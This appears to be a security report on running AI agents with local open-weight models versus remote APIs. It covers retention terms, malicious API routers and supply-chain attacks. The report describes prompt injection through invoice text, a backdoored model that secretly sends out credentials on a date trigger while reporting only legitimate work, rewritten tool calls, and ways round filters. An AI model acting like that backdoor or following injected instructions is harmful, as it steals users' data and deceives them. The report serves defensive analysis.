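# Local open-weight models and remote APIs as trust boundaries for agents with real permissions

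## What must the model behind an agent be trusted with?

A large language model takes text, and often images, as input and produces text as output. It can do office work or programming once someone builds an agent around it: a program that repeatedly prompts the model for the next step and carries it out with tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a mail client. A computer-use agent reads the screen or files of a computer and clicks, types or runs commands on it. Agents have different security needs from chatbots. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) points out that a model that takes one input and produces one output needs only a filter at each end. An agent keeps information between sessions, uses privileged tools such as payment systems, and can do harm through a series of actions that were each permitted.

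The user can supply the model in two ways. The first is to send each request over the internet to a provider, an organisation that runs a model on its own servers and gives or sells access through an API (application programming interface, the channel by which one program calls another). The second is to download open weights and run them. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and they are open when someone releases them for download, usually without the training data. The publisher is whoever releases them, and may be the original developer or a stranger who modified the developer's model. Publishers usually release weights on a model hub, a public repository such as Hugging Face. *SilentCall* (2026) notes that free software such as vLLM and Ollama now lets any user run a tool-using agent on downloaded weights.

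Running a downloaded model instead of calling an API moves a trust boundary, the line in a system that data or instructions cross when they come from a party one does not fully trust. Following an agent through one turn of its work helps show what crosses that line.

### The agent loop

The software around the model is the agent runtime. It builds the model's input, parses the output and executes the actions, in a cycle:

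1. The runtime assembles the input: standing instructions, a description of each available tool, the user's request and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model returns text, tool calls or both. A tool call is a structured request for the runtime to do something, such as run a command or send a file.
3. The runtime executes the calls.
4. The runtime adds the results to the record and sends the whole thing to the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns no more tool calls.

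Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The developer's application runs the tools, except for a few, such as web search, that Anthropic runs on its own servers.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex follows the same pattern, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what each request contains. Codex resends the conversation with every request, so a single late request can hold nearly everything the agent has read up to then, although Codex replaces the conversation with a summary when it grows too long. The provider influences the input as well as the output, because OpenAI's server arranges the pieces into the final prompt and supplies the system message, which carries more weight than anything from the developer or the user.

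### One step of an invoice agent

Suppose an agent reads a firm's mailbox, opens the invoices and pays them through a browser where the owner is already logged in to the bank. Once it has read a supplier's email, opened the attached invoice and brought up the bank's payment form, the model's input for the next step contains the owner's instructions, the text of the email, the amount and account number on the invoice, and a screenshot of the form, which very likely shows the firm's balance.

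The model returns three tool calls. In the format of Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, they would be a left click at the pixel coordinates of the account field, a "type" action with the digits of the supplier's account number, and a request for a new screenshot. The runtime clicks the field, types the digits and sends back a screenshot. A step or two later, the model returns a click on the button that confirms the payment, and the runtime executes it, sending the money.

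To the bank, the agent looks like a logged-in customer. The runtime receives only coordinates and a string of digits, with nothing labeled as a payment, and a wrong account number can have the same format as the right one. One response can also contain enough of these actions to complete a whole multistep operation, so Anthropic advises developers who want a person to confirm consequential actions to ask before each action runs.

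### Seeing the input, determining the output

Anyone who can read the model's input can see the user's data, which here means the firm's correspondence, its balance, and what it owes to each supplier. The runtime carries out the actions in the model's output with the user's permissions, so whoever controls that output can take the firm's money by changing the digits in the "type" action.

Security engineers have older names for these concerns. A statutory definition in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides information security into confidentiality (authorised limits on access and disclosure), integrity (protection against improper modification or destruction) and availability (timely and reliable access). For an agent, these become secrecy, correct action and continued service. The invoice agent loses continued service if its model becomes unavailable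 the day before the rent is due.

When an agent can be made to act wrongly, it can easily be made to leak secrets too. Someone who controls only the model's output can still obtain its input by having the agent send it. Opening a web page is an ordinary browser action, but the page's address can contain the firm's bank details, and OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* counts visiting such an address as transmitting data. Sending data out of a system without its owner's consent is called exfiltration. Egress control exists largely to prevent this, using rules enforced outside the model to limit which network addresses an agent can reach.

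An attacker can influence the model's output in several ways. One is prompt injection, where the attacker puts instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. For example, an attacker could add small print to an invoice stating that the supplier has changed banks and that payment should go to a new account.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a word, a date or an image. The agent in *SilentCall* worked correctly until the system date reached a chosen year. Then, alongside the legitimate call, it made another that sent out credentials, but its reply to the user mentioned only the legitimate work. One way to plant a backdoor is poisoning, which means adding examples to the training data that make the resulting model misbehave.

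A router, a service that forwards requests between the agent and the provider, can also change the model's answer on the way back without altering the model. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) contrasts this with prompt injection, since the agent may receive a harmful response even when the provider produced a harmless one.

All of these end in a tool call that the user did not want. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) builds a threat model on that observation. It places the runtime and the tools inside the trust boundary and treats the language model as an untrusted interpreter of text outside it. The paper examines what the runtime does when a bad call arrives, whatever caused it. Security researchers call a runtime that executes any well-formed call a confused deputy, meaning a program that an outsider induces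 to misuse its authority.

### Gold's argument about code execution

A coding agent sends a programmer's files to a model and receives code and tool calls in return, including shell scripts that run on the programmer's machine. In *Why I Won't Run Untrusted Models in My Coding Agent*, the infrastructure engineer Jake Gold (2026) argues that the model and its provider therefore have "arbitrary code execution" on that machine, meaning they can make it run any program they choose. He concludes that nobody should use a model or an API in a coding agent unless they would just as willingly download and run arbitrary code from the same source.

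How far this argument holds depends on the agent's permissions. It assumes that the agent has a general-purpose tool such as a shell, that the runtime executes the model's requests without an independent check, and that commands run with the user's own rights, outside any sandbox (a restricted environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach). A hostile model can do far less through an agent that can only read a calendar and draft replies. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) notes that a runtime may reject a correctly formatted request or demand authorisation before executing it.

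In practice the assumptions often hold. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents people install on their own computers, such as OpenClaw, run with the full privileges of the user who starts them and have no internal barrier to contain a fault. Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of three common toolkits for building agents, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools the model may call, but none checks by default whether the user has authorised the values in a call, such as the destination of a refund. Developers can add that check themselves. Codex has a sandbox, but Bolin notes that it covers only its built-in shell tool and that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

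The remaining check is the user. *SilentCall* describes users who may review each call at first but, as correct results accumulate, switch to automatic approval and read the agent's summary instead. This is a plausible description of habit rather than a measurement. For *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) set up deliberately weak decoy services and received traffic from 401 sessions already running in a mode that skips approvals. People who send their work through a stranger's unsecured server are probably less careful than most, so the figure is weak evidence of how common the habit is. Approving commands is also an incomplete defence for coding agents, because the model writes the program too, and a flaw it puts there will run later with whatever permissions the finished program has.

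Gold's argument applies to both remote and downloaded models, but Gold trusts Anthropic and OpenAI and no publisher or provider of open weights, reasoning that self-interest and the US legal system will keep the two companies from deliberate malice. The legal reason seems to support less than Gold concludes. Fear of lawsuits restrains a company's management, but it does less to stop a rogue employee, an intruder on the company's servers or a secret government order, any of which could reach the user through the same tool calls.

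Gold's argument about open weights is stronger. Gold compares them to compiled binaries, which a machine can run but which come without source code that a person could read. NIST (2025) similarly writes in its report on attacks against machine learning that organisations may be unable to find vulnerabilities in a model's weights the way they often can in open-source software. Gold's remedy is a model with training code and data open enough for anyone to reproduce it.

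### Four arrangements

"Local agent" is ambiguous because the runtime and the model can be in different places. Codex is local in that its runtime works on the user's machine, but its model normally runs at OpenAI. As Bolin explains, the address Codex sends requests to is a setting, so the user can choose any server that accepts the same format, including one on the same desk. Moving the model changes who sees the input and who determines the output, but not what the runtime is allowed to do. The invoice agent has the same mailbox and logged-in browser wherever its model runs, and it can still receive a fraudulent invoice by email.

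The table shows who the user must trust for each of four model locations when the runtime is on the user's computer.

| Where the model runs | Secrecy | Correct action | Continued service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, direct API | Provider | Provider; also the publisher, if the provider serves someone else's weights | Provider |
| Provider, API through a router | Router and provider | Router and provider; also the publisher, as above | Router and provider |
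| Open weights on rented servers | Server host | Publisher, server host and makers of the serving software | Server host |
| Open weights on one's own machine | Other software on the machine | Publisher, makers of the serving software and other software on the machine | The user, who maintains the hardware |

The table omits the runtime because every row depends on it equally. Zhang and colleagues collected 446 published advisories about flaws in OpenClaw's source code alone. They observe that a model's refusal of a dangerous request does not help if the runtime's parser drops the refusal.

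An agent that uses a router must trust it in addition to the provider. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a router ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the provider, so the router holds the whole exchange as readable text and the agent cannot tell the provider's answer from a substitute. Honest routers read traffic too. OpenRouter, a commercial router, screens requests in transit for child sexual abuse material. Liu and colleagues tested 428 routers and caught 9 injecting malicious code.

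A user who rents a server chooses the weights and the serving software, but the owner's operating system can ordinarily read whatever the model is processing. Some processors can seal off a region of memory even from that operating system. They can also supply attestation, which is cryptographic evidence from hardware about which software is running on a remote machine. Xie and colleagues use attestation to keep a router's operator from reading or altering the traffic.

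The last row is the safest for secrecy against outside companies, but not against every threat. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) treats other programs under the same user account, such as browser extensions and editor plug-ins, as potential eavesdroppers. Its threat model also includes a publisher who releases a malformed model file to attack the software that loads it. Even if the file is sound, a publisher who can influence the agent's actions may be able to breach secrecy. The publisher cannot see the firm's mailbox, but a backdoored model can return the tool call that sends the mailbox out. If the agent may reach any address on the internet, the publisher therefore belongs in the secrecy column as well.

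## What happens to an agent's data at a remote provider?

An agent that calls a remote model sends the provider whatever it has read. The invoice agent sends the firm's mail and invoices, and may also send a private message that pops up while the bank's page is open. A coding agent that opens a configuration file containing a database password sends the password too. An agent does not send files it never opens. The provider also learns which account sent the request, when, and from which network address.

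### Resent history

Like Codex, many agents resend the conversation with each request because the model retains nothing between them. If the runtime trims nothing, an item that first appears in request k of N is sent N − k + 1 times. The agent therefore transmits a password visible in a screenshot first sent with request 3 of 50 a total of 50 − 3 + 1 = 48 times. If each request adds one screenshot, the agent makes 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 screenshot transmissions over the 50 requests.

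The added risk from repetition depends on what the provider keeps. If it deletes every request after answering, 48 transmissions are little worse than one, since the same company sees the password either way. If it logs every request, it holds 48 copies, and anyone who obtains one has the password. Suppose, for illustration, that staff read a random one in a thousand logged requests. A password sent once would have a 0.1% chance of appearing in the sample, and a password sent 48 times would have a chance of about 4.7% (1 − 0.999⁴⁸).

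A runtime can send the password fewer times by trimming old screenshots. If it keeps only the three latest, it sends the screenshot showing the password three times. But if the model has typed the password into a form, the password is also in the text of its tool call, which stays in the conversation history after the screenshot is removed. A summary of the conversation can preserve it too.

An agent can instead leave the history with the provider and send only what is new. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes "message threads", which the company's servers hold in encrypted memory and delete within an hour of their last use. OpenAI offers stored conversations that last until the customer deletes them. With either service, the password crosses the network less often but stays on the provider's servers between steps. Anthropic blocks some thread requests from customers whose contracts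 forbid retention and tells them to resend the full conversation instead.

### From processing to deletion

Encryption protects a request on its way to the provider, but the provider has to decrypt it to run the model. On ordinary servers, the provider could therefore read or copy anything the agent sends. Specialised hardware can restrict this access, but without it the user relies on the provider's promises about how it handles the data. An API router that forwards requests to the provider can also read them.

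After processing an agent's history, providers first cache the intermediate numbers that the model calculated from it, so they don't have to recompute a long history at every step. OpenAI may store these numbers encrypted for up to 24 hours on the machines that run the model. Anthropic holds them in memory and deletes them promptly when the cache expires. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Google also holds them in memory at first, but for some models it moves the overflow to encrypted storage. It deletes the data from both places within 24 hours, and customers can turn off both kinds of caching.

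Providers also keep readable copies to look for abuse. Automated systems scan these copies, and staff may read what the systems flag. Anthropic promises in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that employees cannot, by default, read stored conversations with its most capable models. It says that a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged conversations, and that a tamper-proof log records each access. Customers cannot check from outside whether the company follows these practices.

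The provider may keep a third copy because a feature needs it. OpenAI's Responses API, a common interface for agents, stores responses for at least 30 days unless the developer turns storage off. Uploaded files remain until someone deletes them or they reach an expiry date set by the developer.

### What the three companies promise

The terms differ most between consumer subscriptions and API accounts. Anthropic sets out its terms in *How long do you store my organization's data?* for businesses and *How long do you store my data?* for consumers. Google sets out its terms in *Abuse monitoring* and *Data logging and sharing* for the Gemini API, and in the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* for its consumer assistant. The figures below are the defaults in late 2026, except those for ChatGPT, which come from OpenAI's terms as of 2025.

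| Service | Ordinary retention | Use in training | Longer retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Abuse logs up to 30 days | Only if the customer opts in | Files and stored conversations, until deletion |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Only with express permission | Flagged content up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 |
| Google Gemini API, paid | Abuse logs 55 days | Only if the customer shares data or takes a discount for it | Datasets the customer saves, no set limit |
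| ChatGPT, consumer plans | Until the user deletes a chat, then up to 30 days | Yes, unless the user opts out | Where law or security requires |
| Anthropic Claude, consumer plans | Until the user deletes a chat, then up to 30 days | If the user allows it | Training data up to 5 years, flagged chats up to 2 |
| Google Gemini, consumer plans | 18 months | Yes, unless the user turns off "Keep Activity" | Chats seen by reviewers, up to 3 years |

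Anthropic's pages are hard to reconcile on how long the company keeps API data. The developer documentation states that the company does not retain conversation content by default, except for certain models, while the page for organisations lists a retention period of up to 30 days for API data. A careful customer should plan for 30 days of retention.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, falls under the consumer terms when a programmer signs in with a personal subscription and under the commercial terms when it uses a company's API key. If an employee has allowed training on their personal account's data, using that account for work can put the employer's source code under a five-year retention period.

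Google's consumer terms cover Gemini Spark, an agent that can work through a browser running on Google's own servers. Google processes that browser's cookies, including the ones that keep the user logged in to websites. Someone who steals a login cookie can often get into the account without a password. Spark works only when the Keep Activity setting is on, which also lets Google train on the user's activity. Turning the setting off later does not delete the browser's data, which the user has to remove separately. If Keep Activity is on when Gemini operates apps on an Android phone, trained reviewers look at the screenshots it takes. Google detaches chats from the user's account before passing them to outside reviewers, but a screenshot can still contain identifying details, such as a firm's name on an invoice.

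When Keep Activity is off, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours and does not train on them unless the user sends feedback. People may still review these chats for safety.

Deletion also has limits. Once Anthropic has trained a model on a chat, deleting the chat does not remove its influence from that model. When a user clears their account's history, Google keeps the chats that reviewers have seen, because it no longer links those chats to the account.

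### What zero retention leaves out

Business customers can ask for zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store prompts or responses after it has answered. OpenAI and Anthropic grant it case by case. Google Cloud customers have to change several settings and, for some models, get approval.

Many features fall outside these arrangements because they cannot work without storage. At Anthropic, these include uploaded files, batches of requests processed later, and code that Claude runs on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic generally does not block zero-retention customers from using these features, so a developer can use one without noticing that its data falls under the feature's ordinary retention policy. Zero retention would cover the invoice agent from the previous section fairly well, because its screenshots come from the user's own machine and Anthropic's computer-use tool is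 eligible. An agent that Anthropic hosts is not eligible, and Anthropic keeps its transcripts until the customer deletes them.

Safety monitoring creates more exceptions. Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years regardless of the contract, and it also retains the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI scans images and files, including a computer-use agent's screenshots, for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected images for manual review.

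Data retention also depends on which services the agent uses. When an agent on Google Cloud grounds its answers in Google Search, Google keeps the queries for up to three days. When it uses Google Maps, Google keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days. Customers cannot turn off either kind of logging. Google Cloud also sells access to OpenAI's models and, by default, logs their prompts and responses for up to 30 days. A zero-retention agreement with OpenAI does not carry over, so a customer who has one must apply again with Google Cloud.

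### The reversal of 2026

Until June 2026, a company with a zero-retention contract could expect it to apply to Anthropic's best models. On June 9, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both on its own platform and on other companies' clouds. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now also lists Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, designated on November 9. Anthropic argues that some misuse is visible only across many requests. An attacker might reword a forbidden request hundreds of times until one version works, and a provider that deletes each request immediately will miss the pattern.

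Monitoring can protect the customer too. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse it saw involved credentials stolen from its business customers, and that stolen credentials are hard to detect without watching traffic over time. A firm might be glad if its provider noticed that someone had hijacked its agent. But in exchange, the firm has to let the provider store its invoices for a month. According to The Batch's *Inside Key Changes in Data Policies, Ox Alpha Revealed*, many businesses refused such terms and declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, would not run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions.

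OpenAI took the opposite position in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 19, 2026). It promised to keep offering zero retention and previewed Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across stored requests and reports only the type of activity to OpenAI. The stored content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under keys the customer controls. Anthropic then announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a similar scheme in which monitoring data can stay in the customer's cloud account and alerts go to the customer's staff. Anthropic began phasing it in in the autumn, and meanwhile offers some customers temporary zero retention on the Fable models.

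OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw its promise of zero retention for specific customers and models, with advance written notice. Under one form of withdrawal, it keeps the content in encrypted logs that staff may not read unless the law requires it. Under the other, which it reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, staff may read content that its classifiers flag.

The Batch objects to both schemes on the basis that software that scans data has to be able to read it, even if no employee can. The newsletter also noted that neither company had published an independent audit. These designs usefully limit which people see the data and where it is stored, but the customer still has to trust the provider's software, and the model still has to receive the prompt in readable form.

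Google turns on request logging by default for Gemini API projects created from October 26, 2026 with billing enabled. The logs belong to the developer, and Google does not train on them unless the developer shares them, but they keep another copy of the agent's history on Google's servers for up to 55 days. Google also offers discounts of up to 50% on some models to developers who let it use their data, and asks them not to submit anything sensitive under that plan. A developer who accepts the discount for an agent that reads other people's mail is giving Google data that belongs partly to the people who wrote it.

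### Court orders and breaches

Courts can override a provider's promise to delete data. In May 2025, a US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. The Batch notes that the order covered even chats that users had erased. OpenAI said at the time that the order applied to most ChatGPT plans below the enterprise level and to API customers without a zero-data-retention agreement. The duty to preserve new logs ended on September 26, 2025.

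Under the preservation order, the logs stayed with OpenAI, where a small legal and security team could access them. In November 2025 the court went further and ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld that order in January 2026. The preservation order did not affect zero-retention customers because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve. This is the best evidence that zero retention protects data in a way that a promise of confidentiality does not. According to The Batch, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has explained whether a court could obtain monitoring data held on a customer's own servers in a suit against the AI company.

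A provider can also expose data by accident. *Wiz Research Uncovers Exposed DeepSeek Database Leaking Sensitive Information* (Gal Nagli, 2025) describes a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could query without a password. Researchers at the security company Wiz found it in January 2025. It held more than a million log entries dating back to January 6, including readable chat histories and secret keys. A visitor could also have taken control of the database. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported the problem, but Wiz did not establish how long it had been open or who else had found it. For agents, the exposed chat histories are the main concern, because an agent's chat history contains the files and screens it has read.

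The Mixpanel breach of November 2025 exposed much less. Mixpanel supplied usage analytics for the website where OpenAI's API customers manage their accounts. An attacker got into Mixpanel's systems and exported a dataset. Mixpanel detected the intrusion on November 9 and shared the dataset with OpenAI on November 25. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists the exposed data as names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers. The attacker did not get prompts, responses, passwords or API keys. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and warned customers about phishing. The attacker could still use the exposed data to write a convincing email that tricks an account holder into giving up an API key.

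A shorter retention period would have reduced the data covered by the court order and the data exposed in the open DeepSeek database. It would not have helped in the Mixpanel case, because a customer with zero retention still has an account with a name and an email address.

### What encrypted traffic gives away

An eavesdropper on the network, such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi, cannot read an encrypted conversation but can see the size and timing of each packet. Models usually stream their answers a few words at a time, and encryption hides the words but barely changes their length, so the sequence of packet sizes roughly shows the length of each successive piece of the answer.

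In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Jonathan Bar Or and Geoff McDonald of Microsoft measured how much packet sizes and timing reveal about the topic of a conversation with a model. They asked 28 models about the legality of money laundering in many wordings, mixed these with unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to tell the two apart from packet sizes and timing alone. For many of the models, the classifiers scored above 98% on the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines how many target conversations a classifier finds with how often the conversations it flags are correct matches.

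High scores can mislead when the target is rare, so they also considered a stream with 10,000 ordinary conversations for each one about money laundering. For many models, the classifier's threshold could be set so that every alarm was correct and it still found 5% to 20% of the target conversations. At those rates, someone watching a million ordinary conversations and a hundred on the target topic would identify 5 to 20 of the hundred without flagging any of the million.

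The attack detects whether traffic matches a topic that the eavesdropper chose in advance, and does not recover passwords or account numbers. The experiment used single questions to chatbots. An agent's traffic, with its large uploads and short structured replies, might be easier or harder to classify.

OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random text of varying length to streamed responses, for the receiving program to discard, and Mistral added a similar feature. Sending several words per packet or turning streaming off also makes the pattern harder to detect. Padding reduces the leak but doesn't eliminate it, because timing and total traffic volume still reveal some information. For the invoice agent, this risk is minor compared with the risk from data the provider stores, but it matters for a journalist or lawyer in a country whose government watches the network.

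### The vendor's client software

All of this concerns requests to the model. The agent runtime, which may come from the same vendor, can also collect other data from the computer it runs on. Some of this collection is documented. For example, if a company turns on usage metrics in Claude Code, Anthropic exempts those metrics from zero retention.

On July 8, 2026, China's National Vulnerability Database, which the country's industry ministry runs, warned of a "backdoor" in Claude Code versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196. The alleged backdoor was a hidden function in the client program, not in the model. According to Bork's *China Warns of "Backdoor" in Claude Code*, the warning said the program could send users' location and identity details to remote servers without their consent. The authority told companies to uninstall or upgrade these versions and to restrict the network access of their development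 tools.

Anthropic admitted part of this. In response to an article in the trade publication *International Cyber Digest*, Thariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, described a test launched in March to counter abuse and distillation (training one model on another's answers). The mechanism covertly detected signs that a user's computer was in China. Anthropic has since removed it. A spokesperson said the company had never permitted the use of Claude Code in China.

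Both sides had reasons to put their case strongly. In June Anthropic accused people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba of using about 25,000 fake accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, and in July Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's products. Bork cites no independent technical analysis of what the affected versions transmitted, so the claim about identity details rests on the Chinese authority's word. The admitted part still matters to users elsewhere, because for some months Anthropic shipped a program that had access to people's files and also inspected their environment for a purpose it had not told them about.

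A retention contract offers little protection against a client that collects extra information, because the contract governs only what the provider does with the data it receives. Restricting the client's network access, as the Chinese authority advised, would stop it from contacting unfamiliar servers, but not from adding extra information to the requests it has to send to the vendor.

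## Who can change an agent's actions when the model is remote?

A provider can send back a bad tool call even if it deletes every request on time, and so can anyone who handles the response on its way to the agent. When the invoice agent's model returns a supplier's account number, the digits travel as ordinary text inside a web response. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, protects that text between two machines, so if the agent calls the provider directly, nobody on the network between them can change a digit undetected. A router receives the response over one encrypted connection and forwards it over another, so it can change the account number even when both connections are secure. A company's own gateway for AI traffic can do the same.

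Routers also form chains. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a commentary on *Your Agent Is Mine* by Liu and colleagues, repeats the paper's example of a developer who buys access from a seller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The seller buys from an aggregator, which sends requests through OpenRouter to the company that runs the model. Every party in the chain can read and change everything, but the developer chose only the seller.

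A signature from the provider would let the agent detect a changed tool call. The provider would sign the model's name, the tool call and a random number supplied by the agent, and the agent would refuse any call whose signature did not match. Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signs its tool calls. A draft proposal posted at the IETF, which sets internet standards, describes how providers could sign the exact bytes of a response. A signature would not stop a router from reading the traffic.

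Liu and colleagues tested whether agents notice tampering by building a malicious router and connecting it to OpenClaw, OpenCode, Codex and Claude Code. None of the agents checked whether a response was genuine. Rewritten commands arrived in a valid format every time, and install commands with a swapped package name did so 99.6% of the time. These figures don't measure how often the commands would run, because a permission prompt or a sandbox could still stop them.

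### What 428 routers did

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 routers on Taobao, the second-hand marketplace Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They opened an account with each and ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox, on tasks that normally produce shell commands, package installations and file edits. The agent executed every tool call it received, and the sandbox monitored for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. A separate analysis agent classified the suspicious cases. The researchers counted a router as injecting code only if it had rewritten a tool call to use an attacker-controlled command or package.

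They also planted bait in the traffic: login keys for Amazon's cloud service AWS, which they monitored, and the private key to a small Ethereum wallet.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Injected only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Planted AWS key used afterwards | 0 | 17 |
| Planted wallet emptied | 0 | 1 |

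The wallet held less than $50. Of the two routers that hid their attacks, one began attacking only after the first 50 requests, so a buyer who tests it with ten requests will find nothing wrong. The other attacked only sessions that approved commands automatically and worked on Rust or Go projects. The count of nine is therefore a minimum, since other routers may attack only under conditions that the tests never met.

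The credential figures are harder to interpret. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), another commentary, points out that any server in a chain could have taken the key, so a stolen key does not prove that the router under test took it.

The sample is weak evidence about reputable routers. It comes from the part of the market where fraud seems most likely, and it omits enterprise services, OpenRouter and LiteLLM. Even for paid marketplace routers, one case in 28 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18% at the 95% confidence level, and that range generously assumes the 28 were chosen at random. A well-known company has the same technical ability to rewrite a tool call, but it has a reputation, contracts and customers to lose. An agent that calls the provider directly avoids this attack.

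### Leaked keys and decoys

An honest seller can still route customers' traffic through someone malicious. Liu and colleagues leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in Chinese forums and chat groups that router operators use. Strangers used the key to generate 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure usage), and the traffic exposed more than seven Codex sessions to the account holder. The researchers could not always tell whether a router operator or someone unrelated had picked up the key.

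The researchers also set up decoy routers with weak passwords or known flaws, on 20 domains and 20 network addresses. Other operators found the decoys and built them into their own routes. About 2 billion tokens passed through the decoys, and 99 credentials were readable in 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines. The researchers could have injected commands into all 440 sessions, including the 401 that ran commands without asking for approval. The people running those sessions could not have known that their traffic passed through the decoys.

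### Filters on the user's machine

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a user can install without the provider's help. All the results come from synthetic examples that the researchers generated.

A policy gate refuses shell commands that download from unapproved domains or install unapproved packages. It blocked all 1,000 attack samples and 1% of harmless commands. But an attacker who knew about the gate got past it every time by putting the malicious file on an approved domain or planting a script for a harmless-looking command to run later.

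Anomaly screening scores each tool call for suspicious features. It caught 89% of plain injections and about half of the injections that swapped a package name or waited for a trigger, but it also flagged 6.7% of harmless calls. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless calls, it caught 43.5% of plain injections and almost no swapped packages.

The third defence, a tamper-resistant log of requests and responses, helps an owner work out afterwards which sessions a bad router touched, but it does not stop attacks.

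*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* reports worse results for filtering. The experiment injected 400 different malicious tool calls into each of three programming tasks, using Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. None of the agents blocked any of the calls, even in several of their more restrictive modes. Claude Code's planning mode failed because its ban on changing files is an instruction to the model rather than a check in the runtime. Built-in automatic review failed too, because the review requests went through the same malicious router. The experiment did not test modes in which a person approves each call.

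Adding an allowlist of domains and packages stopped 31% to 44% of the attacks on Claude Code. A separate model that reviewed each call over its own direct connection stopped 39% to 64%. The allowlist did much worse than Liu's gate because many of these attacks edited files or introduced bugs, so there was no domain or package name to check. An allowlist wouldn't protect the invoice agent either, because that attack changes an account number. Users would often have had little reason to suspect anything, since the agents' success rate on their tasks fell by only 1 to 7 percentage points.

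### LiteLLM

LiteLLM is open-source software that companies run as their own router, giving them one interface to more than a hundred models. It was trustworthy and widely used, but attackers compromised it twice in 2026.

On March 24, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the versions stayed up for about 40 minutes. They tried to collect cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets and send them to a lookalike domain. LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner used in its release process. Customers who ran the official container image, a ready-made package of the whole program, were safe because the image pinned its components to specific versions.

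The security company CloudSEK later estimated that the attack reached 2,500 organisations and 430,000 automated build pipelines. According to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026), CloudSEK based these figures on likely exposure, not a count of break-ins, and said they needed independent verification.

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process with stronger checks, but attackers got through again in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that the company had accidentally published in May. Staff noticed, removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but never cancelled it. On October 10 an attacker used the key to obtain a token with full control over LiteLLM's code repositories, then used that access to steal two engineers' tokens.

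Publishing a release normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. That week the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could publish. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Wang notes that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

The malicious version 1.107.0 was released on October 21, this time also as a container image. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports about 49,000 downloads in roughly two hours. The malware ran whenever Python started on the machine, even in programs that never used LiteLLM. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen AWS logins to see which AI models they gave access to. By late October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

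The published accounts of both attacks describe stolen credentials, not altered tool calls. Malicious code inside a router could have done either, and Liu and colleagues treat the March compromise as an example of how attackers could inject commands on a large scale. A company that runs its own router doesn't have to trust an outside operator, but it does depend on the router's developers and on installing updates promptly. Until fixes in August 2026, for example, anyone with an ordinary login to a LiteLLM server could make it send the company's provider keys to any address they chose.

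### The provider, its staff and intruders

With a direct connection, the provider still decides what the agent receives. It can change the model's weights, the system prompt or the settings for choosing each word, and could do so for only one customer. An employee or intruder with enough access could do the same. In May 2025, after xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a political claim in unrelated conversations on the social network X, xAI said that someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation. A system prompt steers an agent's tool calls in the same way it steers a chatbot's replies. Outsiders also break into AI companies, as happened at Hugging Face in July 2026.

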